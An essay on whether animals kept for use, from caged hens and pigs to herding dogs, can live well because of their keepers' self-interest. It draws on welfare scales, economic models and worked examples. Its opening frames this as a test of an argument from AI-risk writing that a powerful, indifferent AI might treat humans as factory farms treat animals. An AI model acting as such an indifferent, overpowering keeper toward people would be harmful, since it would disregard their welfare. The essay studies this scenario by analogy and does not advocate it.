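# Animals kept for use whose lives went reasonably well, and why

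## The claim these animals test, and how to judge whether a life went well

Humans keep most domesticated animals for milk, eggs, meat or wool, or for work such as pulling, carrying, herding and guarding. This is instrumental use, whatever the keeper feels about the animal. During the twentieth century, much of the poultry and pig industry moved into the dense indoor systems that critics call factory farms. These are now the standard example of what happens to a sentient being when a more powerful one has a use for it, and writers on artificial intelligence cite them when they ask how a very capable AI might treat people. Yet humans also kept herding dogs, plough horses, timber elephants and cattle on open pasture because they were useful, and some of these animals appear to have lived reasonably well. If they did, and if their usefulness was what protected them, then factory farming is only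 one possible result of being useful to a more powerful being.

### The claim

The strongest form of the claim is about an indifferent keeper, who cares about an animal's welfare only as far as it affects output or cost. He doesn't want to hurt the animal, but he chooses the cheapest way of housing, feeding and breeding it that delivers the output. Space, comfort and company cost money, so he provides only as much of them as the output will pay for. Few of the possible arrangements are pleasant for the animal, and he has no reason to choose one because it is pleasant. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of AI, argues further that the keeper will breed a different animal if that pays, and will stop using the animal altogether once he finds a cheaper source of the output.

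Laying hens are the usual example. Producers who cared mainly about the number of eggs put hens in cages because that was the cheapest way to get them. *Philosophical ethics and the improvement of farmed animal lives* (Thompson, 2020) repeats an estimate from the industry's critics that most American hens in 2020 still had about as much floor space as a sheet of typing paper. Hens peck at one another's feathers, sometimes fatally, so egg producers trim the tip of the beak, which lowers mortality without requiring more space. Breeders have produced faster-laying birds. Hatcheries kill male chicks soon after they hatch because they lay no eggs, and none of these practices requires ill will toward the animals.

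The claim is about a tendency, and it leaves a gap: the cheapest arrangement might happen to be one that the animal enjoys. The philosopher Bernard Rollin thought that traditional husbandry had largely worked that way. A counterexample has to come out of this gap, which means that it has to show three things:

1. Someone kept the animal for its yield. A pet does not count.
2. The animal had a life worth living, meaning that over the whole of its life good experiences outweighed bad ones for the animal itself.
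3. The keeper's interest in the yield explains why. If kindness or law did the work, the case shows only that somebody cared.

The first two are not enough, as the cage-free hen shows. Farmers keep her for eggs, and the agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk, in *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011), rate her life slightly above zero on a scale that puts the caged hen near the bottom. But she lays fewer eggs a week than the caged hen, and producers did not open the cages to get more eggs. In Europe, The New York Review of Books recounts, a scientific committee told the European Commission that the standard cages and crates did not meet the needs of hens, sows and veal calves, and the European Parliament backed reform. California voters banned all three kinds of confinement in 2008.

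Purchasing pledges are a trickier case. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, describes an American egg producer that announced new cage-free housing after McDonald's pledged to buy cage-free eggs. The producer was presumably thinking of its sales, so in a sense self-interest explained the better housing, but those sales depended on customers and campaigners who cared about hens. Good treatment passes the self-interest test only if it would benefit the keeper even if nobody cared about the animals. The best evidence for that is probably good treatment by keepers with no attachment to their animals, especially if it lapses once the output stops depending on it.

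### Where the line lies

Much recent work on the quality of animals' lives starts from a scale that the Farm Animal Welfare Council, an advisory body to the British government, proposed in *Farm Animal Welfare in Great Britain* (2009). The scale distinguishes a life not worth living, a life worth living and a good life. An animal whose life is not worth living "would be literally better off dead" (quoted in UFAW's *Recent Reports and Comments*, 2010). The Council's example is a broiler, a chicken raised for meat, that goes lame between the second and fourth week of a six-week life and declines until it cannot reach food or water. A good life stands well above the legal minimum and includes opportunities for comfort, pleasure, interest and confidence. The Council doubted that a barren battery cage could ever provide a good life, but this does not mean that every caged hen has a life not worth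 living. Wemelsfelder (2022) calls the idea of a good life scientifically under-developed, but the claim about indifferent keepers depends on the lower boundary, between a life not worth living and a life worth living.

For an animal's life to be worth living, the Council requires that its experiences be positive on balance over its lifetime, that any suffering be necessary, proportionate and minimal, and that everyone involved take care. An indifferent keeper fails the last requirement by definition, so only the balance of experiences is a fair test of him.

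In *Is 'a life worth living' a concept worth having?*, Yeates (2011) includes every experience from the first to the last in the balance, including those of disease, mutilation, transport and slaughter. Zero is the absence of experience, as under a general anaesthetic or after death, and a life below zero is a "life worth avoiding". Yeates also insists on judging a life by its worth to the animal rather than to the farmer, so a very profitable cow can have a life worth avoiding. A life with a positive balance can still include suffering. Mellor (2016), in *Updating Animal Welfare Thinking*, points out that some bad experiences, such as hunger and thirst, can only be relieved temporarily because they drive the behaviour that keeps the animal alive.

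There are no agreed units for measuring how well an animal's life goes, and people disagree even about factory farming, the extreme case. The philosopher David DeGrazia has written that true factory farming makes animals' lives not worth living. Thompson calls this a hasty generalisation. He argues that the serious injuries critics usually list affect only a share of each flock or herd, which may be 2% or 85%, and that some practices they condemn, such as beak trimming, prevent something worse. These are fair points about the evidence. But Thompson reads DeGrazia as saying that the animals have no satisfying experiences at all, and a life can contain plenty of those and still not be worth living. Thompson admits that he finds it hard to see how he could prove his own view.

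### The measures

Lifespan and mortality are the easiest figures to find, and for animals of a century ago they may be the only ones. Age at death mostly reflects the keeper's decision. Farmers slaughter broilers at four to ten weeks, for example, because the meat is ready. It is also unclear how much length of life should count. FAWC's *Education, communication and knowledge application in relation to farm animal welfare* describes a disagreement between people who think a healthy animal loses something by dying early and people who think it loses very little because it cannot imagine the future as humans can. Mortality before slaughter is more informative, but it leaves out animals that live in pain for years.

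Injuries are a more direct sign of what an animal feels. *The Importance of Measurement to Improve the Welfare of Livestock* notes that the anaesthetic lidocaine reduces lameness in dairy cows, which shows that lameness hurts. It also notes that producers routinely record weight gain, deaths and sickness, but may not record lameness or bruising. Judging welfare by a single type of injury can mislead. Caged hens break the keel bone (breastbone) less often than uncaged hens, so an assessor who looked only at keel bones would recommend the cage.

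Body condition and yield are even weaker evidence. Yeates asks why producing large volumes of milk should be valuable in itself to the animal. Using these measures to study instrumental use also risks circularity, because much depends on coupling, the degree to which an animal's output falls when its welfare falls. An assessor who takes high output as a sign of high welfare assumes perfect coupling, and will therefore judge every productive animal to be contented.

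Confined animals sometimes pace, sway or chew on nothing for long periods. Ethologists call these repetitive movements stereotypies, and critics of factory farming cite them as signs of distress. Thompson replies that the dramatic forms are not typical of well-managed farms, that definitions vary (pigs mouthing before a meal may or may not qualify), and that some researchers regard many stereotypies as a way of coping. But if the movement helps an animal cope, the animal has faced some difficulty, and one housed beside it that doesn't make the movement could be worse off.

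In a choice test, an experimenter lets an animal pick between options such as two kinds of floor, or makes it push an increasingly heavy door to reach one of them. The evidence comes from the animal itself, but the test ranks only the options offered, so a hen's preference for one cage over another doesn't show that either is worth living in. Past experience also shapes preferences, so an animal may avoid something good because it is new. Nor can anyone run the test on animals from the past, such as a plough horse of 1900.

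### Expert ratings

Assessing an animal's welfare takes judgement, and the most developed framework for it is the Five Domains model, which David Mellor, a New Zealand welfare scientist, and a colleague devised in 1994 for assessing experiments on animals. *The 2020 Five Domains Model* (Mellor, Beausoleil and colleagues, 2020) sets out four domains of evidence: nutrition, physical environment, health, and behavioural interactions with surroundings, other animals and people. From these the assessor infers the fifth domain, the animal's mental state. Harms are graded from A (none) to E (very severe), and benefits from 0 to +++. For example, access to pasture counts as a benefit only if there is evidence that the animals use it. The model's developers rejected numerical grades from the start, because numbers would suggest a precision that nobody has. They also hold that quality of life can't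 be given a single overall score, because there is no way to determine how much one feeling weighs against another. The model therefore helps an assessor avoid overlooking things, but it doesn't determine whether a life was worth living.

Other researchers have still used the model to produce scores. In *Rethinking the utility of the Five Domains model*, Hampton, Hemsworth and colleagues (2023) describe the usual procedure, in which a convener assembles a panel, hands out summaries of the literature and collects a score for each domain. In one study, the panel rated shooting wild camels in the chest from the ground at 4 on a scale of 0 to 5 for suffering beforehand, and at D on a scale of A to H for the manner of death. Few of the studies report how they chose the panel. There is no clear rule for adding the domain scores together, and hardly anyone has checked whether a second panel would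 agree with the first. Panellists may also favour the practices they know, as zoo staff may favour their zoo's. Hampton and colleagues still value the model as a checklist. They found few applications to livestock, none of which gave scores, so the model offers no ranking of farming systems.

Retail labels rank farming systems mostly by what the farmer provides, so how the animals fare has to be judged separately. *Global Animal Partnership's 5-Step Animal Welfare Rating Standards* run from no cages, crates or crowding at Step 1 to a whole life on one farm at Step 5+.

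Norwood and Lusk's book is a rare attempt to rate whole systems on a single scale with both negative and positive scores. Norwood assigned the scores, which apply to farms in the United States and run from −10 to 10. Knutsson (2013) published the table with correspondence in which Norwood explained it. "Breeders" are the parent stock.

| System | Breeders | Animals raised for the product |
|---|---|---|
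| Beef | 8 | 6 |
| Milk | – | 4 |
| Veal | – | −8 |
| Chicken meat | −4 | 3 |
| Pork, conventional | −7 | −2 |
| Pork, crate-free | −5 | −2 |
| Pork, shelter and pasture | 4 | 4 |
| Eggs, caged | 3 | −8 |
| Eggs, cage-free | 3 | 2 |

Norwood told Knutsson that the scores were "little more than judgment calls". He focused on the emotions he thought an animal feels through its life. Long-lasting conditions, such as the sow's crate and the near-starvation of broiler breeders, therefore weighed heavily, while slaughter hardly counted because it is brief. Higher mortality lowered the cage-free hen's score relative to the caged hen's. He also marked eggs down for the killing of male chicks, and would have done so even if the chicks felt nothing, so the egg scores reflect some moral distaste as well as welfare. He tried to score the average animal but conceded that he might have scored the median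 one, which would leave out rare and terrible cases.

Tomasik (2009), in *Comments on Compassion, by the Pound*, found the scores far too optimistic when he read the book in draft. He would not accept 45 mildly pleasant days if he had to be slaughtered at the end of them, and he hoped the scores already included the pain of death. Norwood's later answers suggest that they mostly did not. That makes the broiler's score of 3 doubtful. The beef animal's 6 is more reliable, because the animal lives for over a year and its death is a smaller part of its life. The table's ranking, with cattle and pastured pigs at the top and veal calves and caged hens at the bottom, is more reliable than any single score.

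### Two sources of error

Working dogs and timber elephants come to mind as counterexamples because they seem to have done well. Anyone who collects cases this way will find that use and welfare go together, whatever the truth about animals in general. One sound case is enough to refute the claim that instrumental use always leads to misery, but it is weak evidence against the claim that such use tends to, particularly when farms hold some 24 billion chickens at any one time. It helps to find the same kind of animal doing the same work under keepers who treated it badly, and to ask what differed. Observation can be biased in the same way. Thompson reports that visitors to a poultry house will see a fair amount of open floor, but adds that the hens may be huddling because a visitor has come in.

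The other error is to average over only the animals the keeper retained. Anyone counting lame birds at the slaughterhouse will miss the Council's lame broiler, which dies on the shed floor. Surplus animals, which a system produces but the keeper doesn't want, are even easier to leave out. Norwood gives the dairy cow 4 and the veal calf −8, and veal calves are largely the male offspring of dairy cows, which must calve to give milk. Suppose that each cow's lifetime comes with *k* veal calves. The average per animal is then (4 − 8*k*)/(1 + *k*), which reaches zero at *k* = ½, or one calf to every two cows. If each life is instead weighted by its length, and the cow lives ten times as long as the calf, the average reaches zero at five calves per cow. Many surplus calves go for beef rather than veal, so neither figure describes a real herd. But the choice between the two weightings decides whether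 milk production counts as good or bad for the animals it creates, and that choice depends on how much the length of a life should count, which is unsettled.

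## When a keeper's self-interest pays for welfare, and where it stops

Rollin (2009), in *Veterinary Ethics and Production Diseases*, argues that under traditional husbandry a producer "did well if and only if the animals did well". If he is right, self-interest protected farm animals for some ten thousand years, and even an indifferent keeper would have had to treat them decently.

### Rollin's contract

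Rollin uses "husbandry" to mean putting animals in surroundings that suit their nature and adding what nature does not reliably provide, such as food in a famine, protection from predators, and help with a difficult birth. He calls this roughly a fair contract, since both animals and keepers were better off. Society needed a law against cruelty only to deal with sadists, because a farmer who neglected his animals lost money, and Rollin thinks self-interest is a stronger sanction than law.

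"If and only if" means that owners of thriving animals prospered and owners of suffering animals did not. An indifferent keeper would accept suffering animals that made money, so self-interest protects animals only if suffering ones are never profitable.

According to Rollin, such animals became possible when farmers acquired vaccines, antibiotics, hormones, ventilation systems and machinery. He calls these technological "sanders", as in sanding down a square peg until it fits a round hole. A nineteenth-century farmer who put 100,000 hens in cages in one building would have lost them all to disease within a month, he says, whereas today such buildings are normal. The hens still suffer, but in ways that no longer reduce the number of eggs. Rollin attributes the change to fear of food shortages after the Depression, the expected loss of farmland to cities, and the reluctance of farm people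 who had spent the war in cities to return to dull rural areas. He doesn't blame cruelty. In 2009 he dated the change to after the Second World War, but the abstract of Rollin (2018), in *On biotechnology and animal welfare*, dates it to the Industrial Revolution.

### How tight the old link was

Rollin argues for the old link mostly by reasoning about what would have happened to a careless farmer, and the historical record is messier. The historian Abigail Woods has studied what British pig producers and their advisers wrote between about 1910 and 1965. In *Rethinking the History of Modern Agriculture*, she disputes the usual story of a one-way shift after 1945 from small mixed farms to large intensive ones.

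Some British farmers tried factory-style pig keeping soon after the First World War, over a decade before penicillin. They kept pigs indoors on concrete, had sows give birth in crates, and ran into disease almost at once. One producer reported that about 30% of his pigs died before maturity. Sandy McGuckian, an early convert to indoor fattening in Ireland, asked government vets for help in 1926, and by 1936 he was losing 40–50% of his pigs. Mortality halved after he moved sows and piglets into insulated huts on pasture and built a warm, dry fattening house with outdoor yards.

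This is partly what Rollin would predict. Sick pigs cost McGuckian money, and he ended up treating them better. But it took ten years. Many indoor pigs were ill, and coughing was so common in the larger pig houses that many farmers thought it was normal. Much of the disease slowed the pigs' growth rather than killing them, and a farmer can stay in business for a long time with sick, slow-growing pigs.

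The "sweat box" is harder to reconcile with Rollin's account, which lists ventilation among the inventions that broke the link between a keeper's self-interest and his animals' welfare. Jimmy Jordan, who kept 4,000 pigs in County Down, noticed in the 1950s that pneumonia seemed to do less damage in summer and in dirty houses. He lowered the roof and shut off the ventilation by sealing the door and closing the windows. The pigs lived in heat and near-total humidity, at up to four times the density of other indoor systems, and nobody cleaned the house between batches. They grew with an efficiency that conventional houses rarely matched. A government committee later found that the pigs had hardly any space and were quickly covered in excrement. By 1965, 25 to 30 producers on the British mainland had copied the method. Antibiotics were on sale by then, so the sweat box doesn't clearly show what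 was possible without them, but Jordan's own changes were to the roof, the door and the windows.

Antibiotics also came too late to have started the move to confinement. *Applied Animal Ethics in Industrial Food Animal Production* dates the start of intensification to American poultry farms in the 1930s, and notes that infectious disease increased as housing became denser. Antibiotics probably helped confinement spread, though in British pig farming they could not cure several of the costliest diseases.

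The animal welfare scientist David Fraser proposed a different cause in *An alternative interpretation*, a paper for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. He argues that once refrigeration and road transport allowed meat to travel, many farmers ended up selling to a few large processors and competing with one another across whole continents. Average profit on an American pig, on farms that both bred and fattened them, fell from about $21 in 1974–79 to $7 in the 1980s and $4 in the 1990s, not adjusted for inflation. A family with 120 sows and 2,000 pigs a year would have earned about $42,000 a year in the 1970s and about $8,000 in the 1990s. Farmers had to expand or leave, and those who stayed cut bedding, space and staff time. Fraser offers this as a hypothesis and admits that it is greatly oversimplified. He also grants that antibiotics probably allowed densities that would otherwise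 have been impossible.

Fraser doesn't address Rollin by name, but his account undermines the contract. He says that farmers with a decent profit per animal could afford space and bedding "even if they were not cost-effective". If so, farmers paid for some of the comfort on the old farms out of their margin because they cared or because it was the custom, not because it served their interests. An indifferent keeper would have withheld that comfort in 1950, just as a struggling farmer did in 1990.

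Some animals on those farms also did badly. Fraser notes that confinement reduced deaths from predators and harsh weather, so animals kept outdoors must have been dying of both. Rollin himself says that the traditional vet treated a sick animal only if treatment was cost-effective. In 1981 a group of American agricultural scientists equated welfare with productivity, and Rollin replied that productivity is a property of a whole operation, while welfare is a property of an individual animal. His objection also applies to his own view, because a shepherd can have a good year with his flock as a whole even if some of the lambs starve.

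The weaker claim that a keeper's self-interest used to be more closely tied to his animals' welfare still holds. Neglect that killed or stunted many animals was ruinous to a farmer who had no cheap way to prevent the deaths, and became less ruinous once he had one. Milder suffering, or suffering confined to a few animals, may never have cost him much.

### McInerney's curve

The agricultural economist John McInerney treats the link as a matter of degree. In a lecture in New Zealand, McInerney (2002) drew a curve with the animal's productivity on the horizontal axis and its perceived welfare on the vertical. He also wrote a report on the subject for the British farming ministry in 2004, and NZIER, a New Zealand economics institute, took its own version of the curve from that report.

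The curve begins at point A, with an animal that nobody is exploiting, such as a wild one. Feeding it, sheltering it and treating its diseases raise its productivity and its welfare together, up to point B. Beyond B the keeper can still raise its productivity, but only by methods that make its life worse. At point C the stress is so great that the animal can't survive and the system collapses.

McInerney says that if nobody values the animal's welfare, it is rational to operate as close to C as is prudent. An indifferent keeper has no reason to stop at B, because nothing in his accounts changes there. In practice the law forbids the worst treatment, and most farmers and shoppers care enough to prefer something between the legal minimum and B. *In what sense does animal welfare have an economic value?* (McInerney, 2016) describes welfare as a "free good", which keepers over-exploit because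 using it up costs them nothing. McInerney places free-range and organic farms towards B, and caged hens and the most intensive feedlots towards C.

Rollin argues that the husbandman stayed near B because he had no means of going further. McInerney agrees that new techniques opened up the rest of the curve, but he never regarded B as stable, since somebody always stands to gain by passing it. The sweat box fits McInerney's account better, because farmers passed B there by closing a window, which took no new technique.

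McInerney says the curve is a conceptual model and that he did not derive it from data. It can't show how far apart B and C are for any particular animal, or whether life near C is worth living. Any good counterexamples among working animals and grazing herds probably come from uses in which B and C are close together, so that the most profitable treatment is also nearly the best for the animal.

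He does argue, from diminishing returns, that the last increases in output harm welfare the most. Making an intensive system slightly less intensive should therefore help the animals a good deal at little cost. He estimates that even if farm costs rose by 10%, the shop price would rise by only about 2.5%, because the farm accounts for about a quarter of it. So a keeper who cared even slightly about the animals' welfare might treat them much better than an indifferent one would.

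On modern farms, better welfare still raises productivity up to a point. *Economics and Animal Welfare* (2014), a set of teaching notes from the campaign group World Animal Protection, says that animals grow faster and release their milk more readily when farmers handle them gently, and that healthier animals need fewer drugs. In interviews with Danish agricultural students reported in *For the Sake of Production*, the most widely shared view was that welfare matters because it improves productivity. By welfare, the students mostly meant feed, water, space, rest, health and little stress. People in the Brazilian pig industry disagreed about whether welfare pays. *Waiting for markets to change me* quotes one who said that without thermal comfort "you do not produce", and another who said that "it still pays off financially to disrespect" animal welfare. Both may be right, because an overheated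 pig grows slowly but a bored one may grow normally.

The loss also has to fall on the person who handles the animal. Bruises always reduced a carcass's value, but producers and hauliers had little reason to be careful while somebody else bore the loss. *The Effect of Economics on the Welfare of Cattle, Pigs, Sheep* cites a 1981 finding by the livestock scientist Temple Grandin that bruises fell by half when producers had to pay for them, although the cattle and the value of an unbruised carcass had not changed.

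### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A keeper chooses an amount of care, *c*, for an animal. Care covers everything he spends on its comfort and health, and costs 5*c*. The animal's output is worth 100√*c*, so more care always increases output, but each extra unit of care adds less than the one before. His profit is 100√*c* − 5*c*.

He keeps adding care until the next unit brings in only what it costs. An extra unit of care adds 50/√*c* to the value of the output and costs 5. These are equal at *c* = 100, so he chooses that amount. The output is worth 1,000, the care costs 500, and he earns 500.

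Now a new technique, perhaps a drug or a different kind of housing, makes the output worth 500 + 40√*c*. The output is worth 500 even with no care, and care adds less than it did before. An extra unit of care now adds 20/√*c*, which equals 5 when √*c* = 4, so the keeper chooses *c* = 16.

| | Care | Value of output | Cost of care | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 100 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
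| New technique | 16 | 660 | 80 | 580 |
| New technique with the old amount of care | 100 | 900 | 500 | 400 |

The keeper gains 80, or 16%, and care falls by 84%. The animal produces a third less, but he saves more on care than he loses in output. An observer who knew only that he had adopted a more profitable technique might assume that the animal was now producing more.

The flat 500 affects whether the keeper adopts the technique, which he will do if the flat amount exceeds 420, but not how much care he gives. The level of care depends on *k*, the number in front of the square root, which represents coupling. He chooses *c* = (*k*/10)², so when *k* falls to 40% of its old value, care falls to 16%. The exact square comes from my choice of formula. More generally, an indifferent keeper responds to what a little more care would bring in, not to the animal's total value. In the example, the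 animal is worth more to him after the change than before, but he looks after it much less.

Coupling doesn't have to be perfect to protect the animal. Suppose the animal's life is worth living whenever *c* is at least 25. The keeper will provide that much as long as *k* is at least 50, half its original value of 100. A technique that lowered *k* to 60 would make the animal worse off but still leave it with a life worth living.

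We can add Fraser's competition to the same example. A kind keeper who wants to go on giving 100 units of care earns 500 with the old method, more than he would with the new one. If his rivals bid up the rent on farm buildings to 580, the point at which a keeper using the new method only breaks even, the kind keeper loses 80 a year and can carry on only if he has money from somewhere else.

### Output per animal and profit per building

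The discussion so far has assumed that the keeper has one animal. When he keeps many in the same building, he can gain from treatment that makes each one less productive.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a building holds 100 hens and each lays 280 eggs a year, for a total of 28,000. The keeper adds 50 hens, and the crowding reduces laying to 240 eggs per hen. The building now produces 36,000 eggs a year. Output per hen has fallen by 14%, but output per building has risen by 29%. The added hens lay 12,000 eggs, which more than makes up for the 4,000 lost from the original 100.

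Those 50 hens also have to eat. If feed is the only extra cost and every hen eats the same amount, crowding is profitable only while a year's feed for one hen costs less than 160 eggs sell for (8,000 divided by 50). At an invented price of 10 cents an egg, the limit is $16 a hen, or $800 for the 50.

The cost of space also matters. If the keeper rented half of a second identical building and housed all 150 hens at the original density, they would lay 42,000 eggs a year, 6,000 more than when crowded. He crowds them only if the yearly rent on the half building is more than those 6,000 eggs are worth. When space is cheap enough, the indifferent keeper spreads his animals out, which is the main reason to look at herds on open pasture.

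*Animal welfare and efficient farming* reports that broiler farms also earn higher returns as they put more birds in a given space, even though more of the birds go lame and more have bruises and scratches. In feedlots, cattle fed a lot of grain and little roughage gain weight quickly, but some develop liver abscesses and some die. Rollin, in *Why is agricultural animal welfare important?*, explains that owners accept this because the extra weight on the other cattle more than makes up for the sick ones, so a better diet would make the feedlot as a whole less profitable.

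McInerney's horizontal axis needs careful reading because he defines productivity as the useful output from one unit of a resource, which can be an animal, a building or a sack of feed. Crowding makes each hen less productive but the building more productive. The keeper's accounts would show only a better year, while an assessor who looked at eggs per hen would notice that something was wrong.

### The most he will pay to save an animal

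An animal falls ill, and without treatment it will die. How much will an indifferent keeper spend on it?

If an animal dies, its keeper can either do without it or replace it. If he does without it, he loses everything it would still have yielded, including its eventual sale price, minus the cost of keeping it until then. If he replaces it, he restores the yield but pays for the replacement. He will choose whichever option costs him less, so he won't pay more than that amount to prevent the death.

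If a cow has a remaining net value of 900 and replacing her with an equally useful cow would cost 600, the keeper will pay up to 600 for a cure that is sure to work. If the cure works half the time, he will pay up to 300. If he can sell the sick cow for slaughter today, he subtracts that price from his limit, because treating her means giving up the sale. For a single laying hen, almost any vet's bill is above the limit.

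Saving an animal can be worth more to a keeper than his average profit per animal. A pig that is nearly ready for sale has already eaten most of its feed, and the keeper can't get that money back, so its remaining net value is close to its full price even if his average profit is $4. A thin margin limits routine attention more, because he has to pay for that on every animal. At an invented wage of $12 an hour, 20 extra minutes per pig would use up the whole $4. Rollin makes this complaint about modern farms in *Animal Rights as a Mainstream Phenomenon*, noting that a family could once live on 50 dairy cows and now needs thousands.

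The ceiling also depends only on what the keeper would lose. If a cow is lame but will go on giving nearly as much milk, the keeper will spend no more on her foot than the missing milk is worth. In husbandry as Rollin describes it, an animal that was not worth treating at least got a good death. An indifferent keeper can also leave the cow in pain for as long as she earns more than her feed costs.

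Scarcity can protect an animal, but only by raising the cost of replacing it. If equally useful cows become hard to find and the price of one rises from 600 to 800, the keeper will spend up to 800 on a sick cow. He won't spend more than her remaining value, here 900, because beyond that he would rather do without her. If the shortage also raises the price of milk, her remaining value rises too, because her milk is worth more. He will spend at most 50 on an old cow with a remaining value of 50, even if she is the last one in the district. Training protects an animal in the same way as scarcity, and it accounts for much of what a herding dog costs to replace.

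## Working dogs: skill that is hard to force

An Australian farmer can often get a young herding dog for free. The dog takes about a year to become reliable, and some never do, so a good dog is harder to replace than its price suggests. Its skill may also protect it if frightened or unwilling dogs work badly, because then even a keeper who wanted only the work would have a reason not to hurt it.

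### What the work demands

On New Zealand sheep farms, a heading dog circles to the far side of a flock and positions itself to gather, stop or turn the sheep. A huntaway drives them from behind by barking. Both jobs take more than hard running. A heading dog that comes in too close or too fast scatters the sheep, and the farmer may be several hundred metres away, able to whistle but not to correct each step.

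A guide dog has to notice kerbs, obstacles and cars that its handler can't see, and must refuse a command that would take them both into traffic. A detection dog searches for an odour that its handler can't smell. The handler can drag the dog along a row of suitcases but can't make it pay attention, and if it doesn't sniff, he may conclude that the suitcases are clean.

### Pain for effort, rewards for care

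In *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984), the economist Stefano Fenoaltea asked when slave owners would rely on pain and when on rewards. The same calculation might apply to owners of working dogs, though this does not imply any likeness between a slave and a dog.

Fenoaltea distinguishes work that mostly takes effort from work that mostly takes care. An overseer can whip a man into carrying more ore, but whipping works less well for careful work. As Dari-Mattiacci summarises the argument in *Slavery and Freedom*, the prospect of pain makes people anxious, and anxious people are careless. Fenoaltea cites psychological research on arousal and notes that anger improves physical performance but not mental performance. An owner who wants the most from his slaves will therefore use pain for heavy labour and rewards, including eventual freedom, for careful work.

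Mining gives some support for this. At the silver mines of Potosí, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it at the seam were free. Owners in the Chocó region of Colombia freed slave miners at high rates, which fits the pattern because these miners extracted precious metal from loose deposits, a job that takes more care than strength.

Carelessness also does more damage when the worker handles something valuable. Fenoaltea estimates that an American slave in 1860 worked with about $200 of property that bad handling could damage, a quarter of the average slave's price. In a Roman vineyard, the improvements to the land were worth about as much per slave as the slave himself. A herding dog is closer to the vineyard slave in this respect, because the flock it handles is worth far more than the dog.

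Dari-Mattiacci, who works on law and economics, explains the same pattern by what the master can observe. If the master can easily tell whether a slave has worked, he can rely on threats, which he needn't carry out on anyone who complies, whereas he would have to give a reward every time. If he can't tell, he will sometimes punish good work by mistake, and each punishment harms someone he has paid to buy or train. According to *Slavery and Information* (2013), the published version of the argument, slaves whose work was hard to observe were more likely to gain their freedom in Rome and in the Atlantic world.

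Scent detection fits this second account especially well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a handler mistakes one in 100 of his dog's good searches for a bad one. If he relies on punishment, each mistake makes the dog wary of searching and costs him $50 in lost work. If he relies on treats, each good search costs him 5 cents. Over 100 good searches, punishment costs him $50 and treats about $5. Treats remain cheaper unless he misjudges fewer than about one good search in a thousand.

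The two accounts are hard to tell apart because work that needs care is usually also hard to observe. Dogs might help separate them, since a dog moving sheep through a yard works where the farmer can see it, while a dog mustering on a hillside may be out of sight. If farmers punished yard dogs more than hill dogs when both jobs took equal care, that would support Dari-Mattiacci's account.

### How far the model carries over to dogs

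*The Animal Welfare Science of Working Dogs* (Cobb, Otto and Fine, 2021) reviews a decade of research and reports that training with rewards alone is more effective than training with punishment, such as shock collars, or with a mixture of the two. Dogs trained only with rewards learn faster and respond more consistently. They also suffer less pain, behave more optimistically, and are less often reported to be aggressive.

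This is what Fenoaltea would predict for careful work. But he also predicts that punishment works well for work that is mostly effort, and the review doesn't separate the two kinds of work. If rewards beat punishment even for plain hauling, then pain is a poor way to train dogs, and their skill isn't what protects them. Punishment may also work better for stopping a dog from doing something than for getting it to do something difficult, since leaving a sheep alone takes little judgement.

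Cobb and colleagues add that many people still use aversive methods despite the known risks to dogs. Some may not know that rewards work better. McGuckian, the Irish pig farmer, was slow to change even when his pigs were dying. A harsh dog trainer gets a much weaker signal that he should change, because his dogs may still work well enough and he never sees how well they would have worked with kinder training.

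Even when a keeper uses rewards, a dog gets much less than a skilled slave sometimes did. Dari-Mattiacci argues that slaves' rewards had to grow with the complexity of the task, and some Roman freedmen became richer than senators. A detection dog will do very complex work for a ball or a piece of food. The dog's skill gives its handler a reason to train it kindly, but doesn't get it a larger share of what it produces.

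Dog keepers can also breed for willingness. Cobb and colleagues describe working dogs as selected for high motivation, and report that dogs absorbed in a rewarding task override the signals that normally make them drink. Dehydration makes heat injury more likely, which is a major and preventable cause of illness and death in these dogs. A willing dog may therefore work until it collapses, and an indifferent keeper's only reason to stop it in time would be that he wanted to use it again the next day.

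### What an Australian farmer loses when a dog dies

*Estimating the Economic Value of Australian Stock Herding Dogs* (Arnott, Early and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 812 owners to estimate what herding dogs cost and what their work is worth. The owners volunteered, many of them probably because they were keen on dogs. The researchers recruited them through kelpie societies and herding trials, among other channels, and offered a chance to win dog food.

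Over a ten-year working life, the median dog cost AU$7,763, of which AU$6,000 went on food and routine health care. The researchers valued its work over that time at AU$40,000, based on five hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks a year, at a farmhand's wage of AU$20 an hour. They assumed eight weeks based on a sheep farmer's calendar, and the estimate leaves out any work the dog does in the rest of the year. It also treats an hour of a dog's work as equal to an hour of a person's, though a person would need a vehicle or a horse and couldn't run across the backs of penned sheep.

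Owners dismissed about one recruit in five, usually after its first birthday. The dogs that succeeded had a median retirement age of ten. At retirement, owners kept 43% of these dogs as companions or for breeding, had 21% put down and rehomed 5%. The other 31% died while still working. Ten is a good age to finish a physically demanding career, since studies of pet dogs put the median age at death at ten to twelve. But the figures are not directly comparable, because the pet studies include dogs that died young and the retirement figure leaves out every dog that failed.

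The researchers also asked owners the most they would spend on vet care to get their best dog back to work. The median answer was AU$1,001–2,000. Arnott and colleagues find this puzzlingly low compared with AU$40,000 of work, and suggest that owners undervalue their dogs because they paid so little for them. Of the dogs that came from someone else, 35% were free and another 34% cost less than AU$500.

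But a farmer whose dog dies doesn't lose AU$40,000. A farmer who doesn't care about the dog itself will pay no more to save it than its remaining net value or its replacement cost, whichever is smaller. The paper's cost tables give rough figures for both.

| Cost of replacing a typical herding dog | AU$ |
|---|---|
| Purchase | 250 |
| Training time | 240 |
| Allowance for recruits that fail | 273 |
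| **Total if other dogs cover the work** | **763** |
| One year of the lost dog's work | 4,000 |
| **Total if nothing covers the work** | **4,763** |

The table doesn't list food and routine care separately because the farmer stops paying for the dead dog's when he starts paying for its replacement's. A dog's remaining net value is usually much higher than either total. A dog does AU$4,000 of work a year and costs AU$700 to keep, so one with five years left is worth AU$16,500. Replacement cost therefore sets the ceiling for nearly all of a dog's career.

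The median answer falls between the two totals, at the bare cost of a new dog plus between 6% and 31% of a year's work. That seems reasonable for an owner with three dogs, the median in the survey, since the other two can cover some of the work. Many new dogs also learn on the job and are presumably useful before the year ends.

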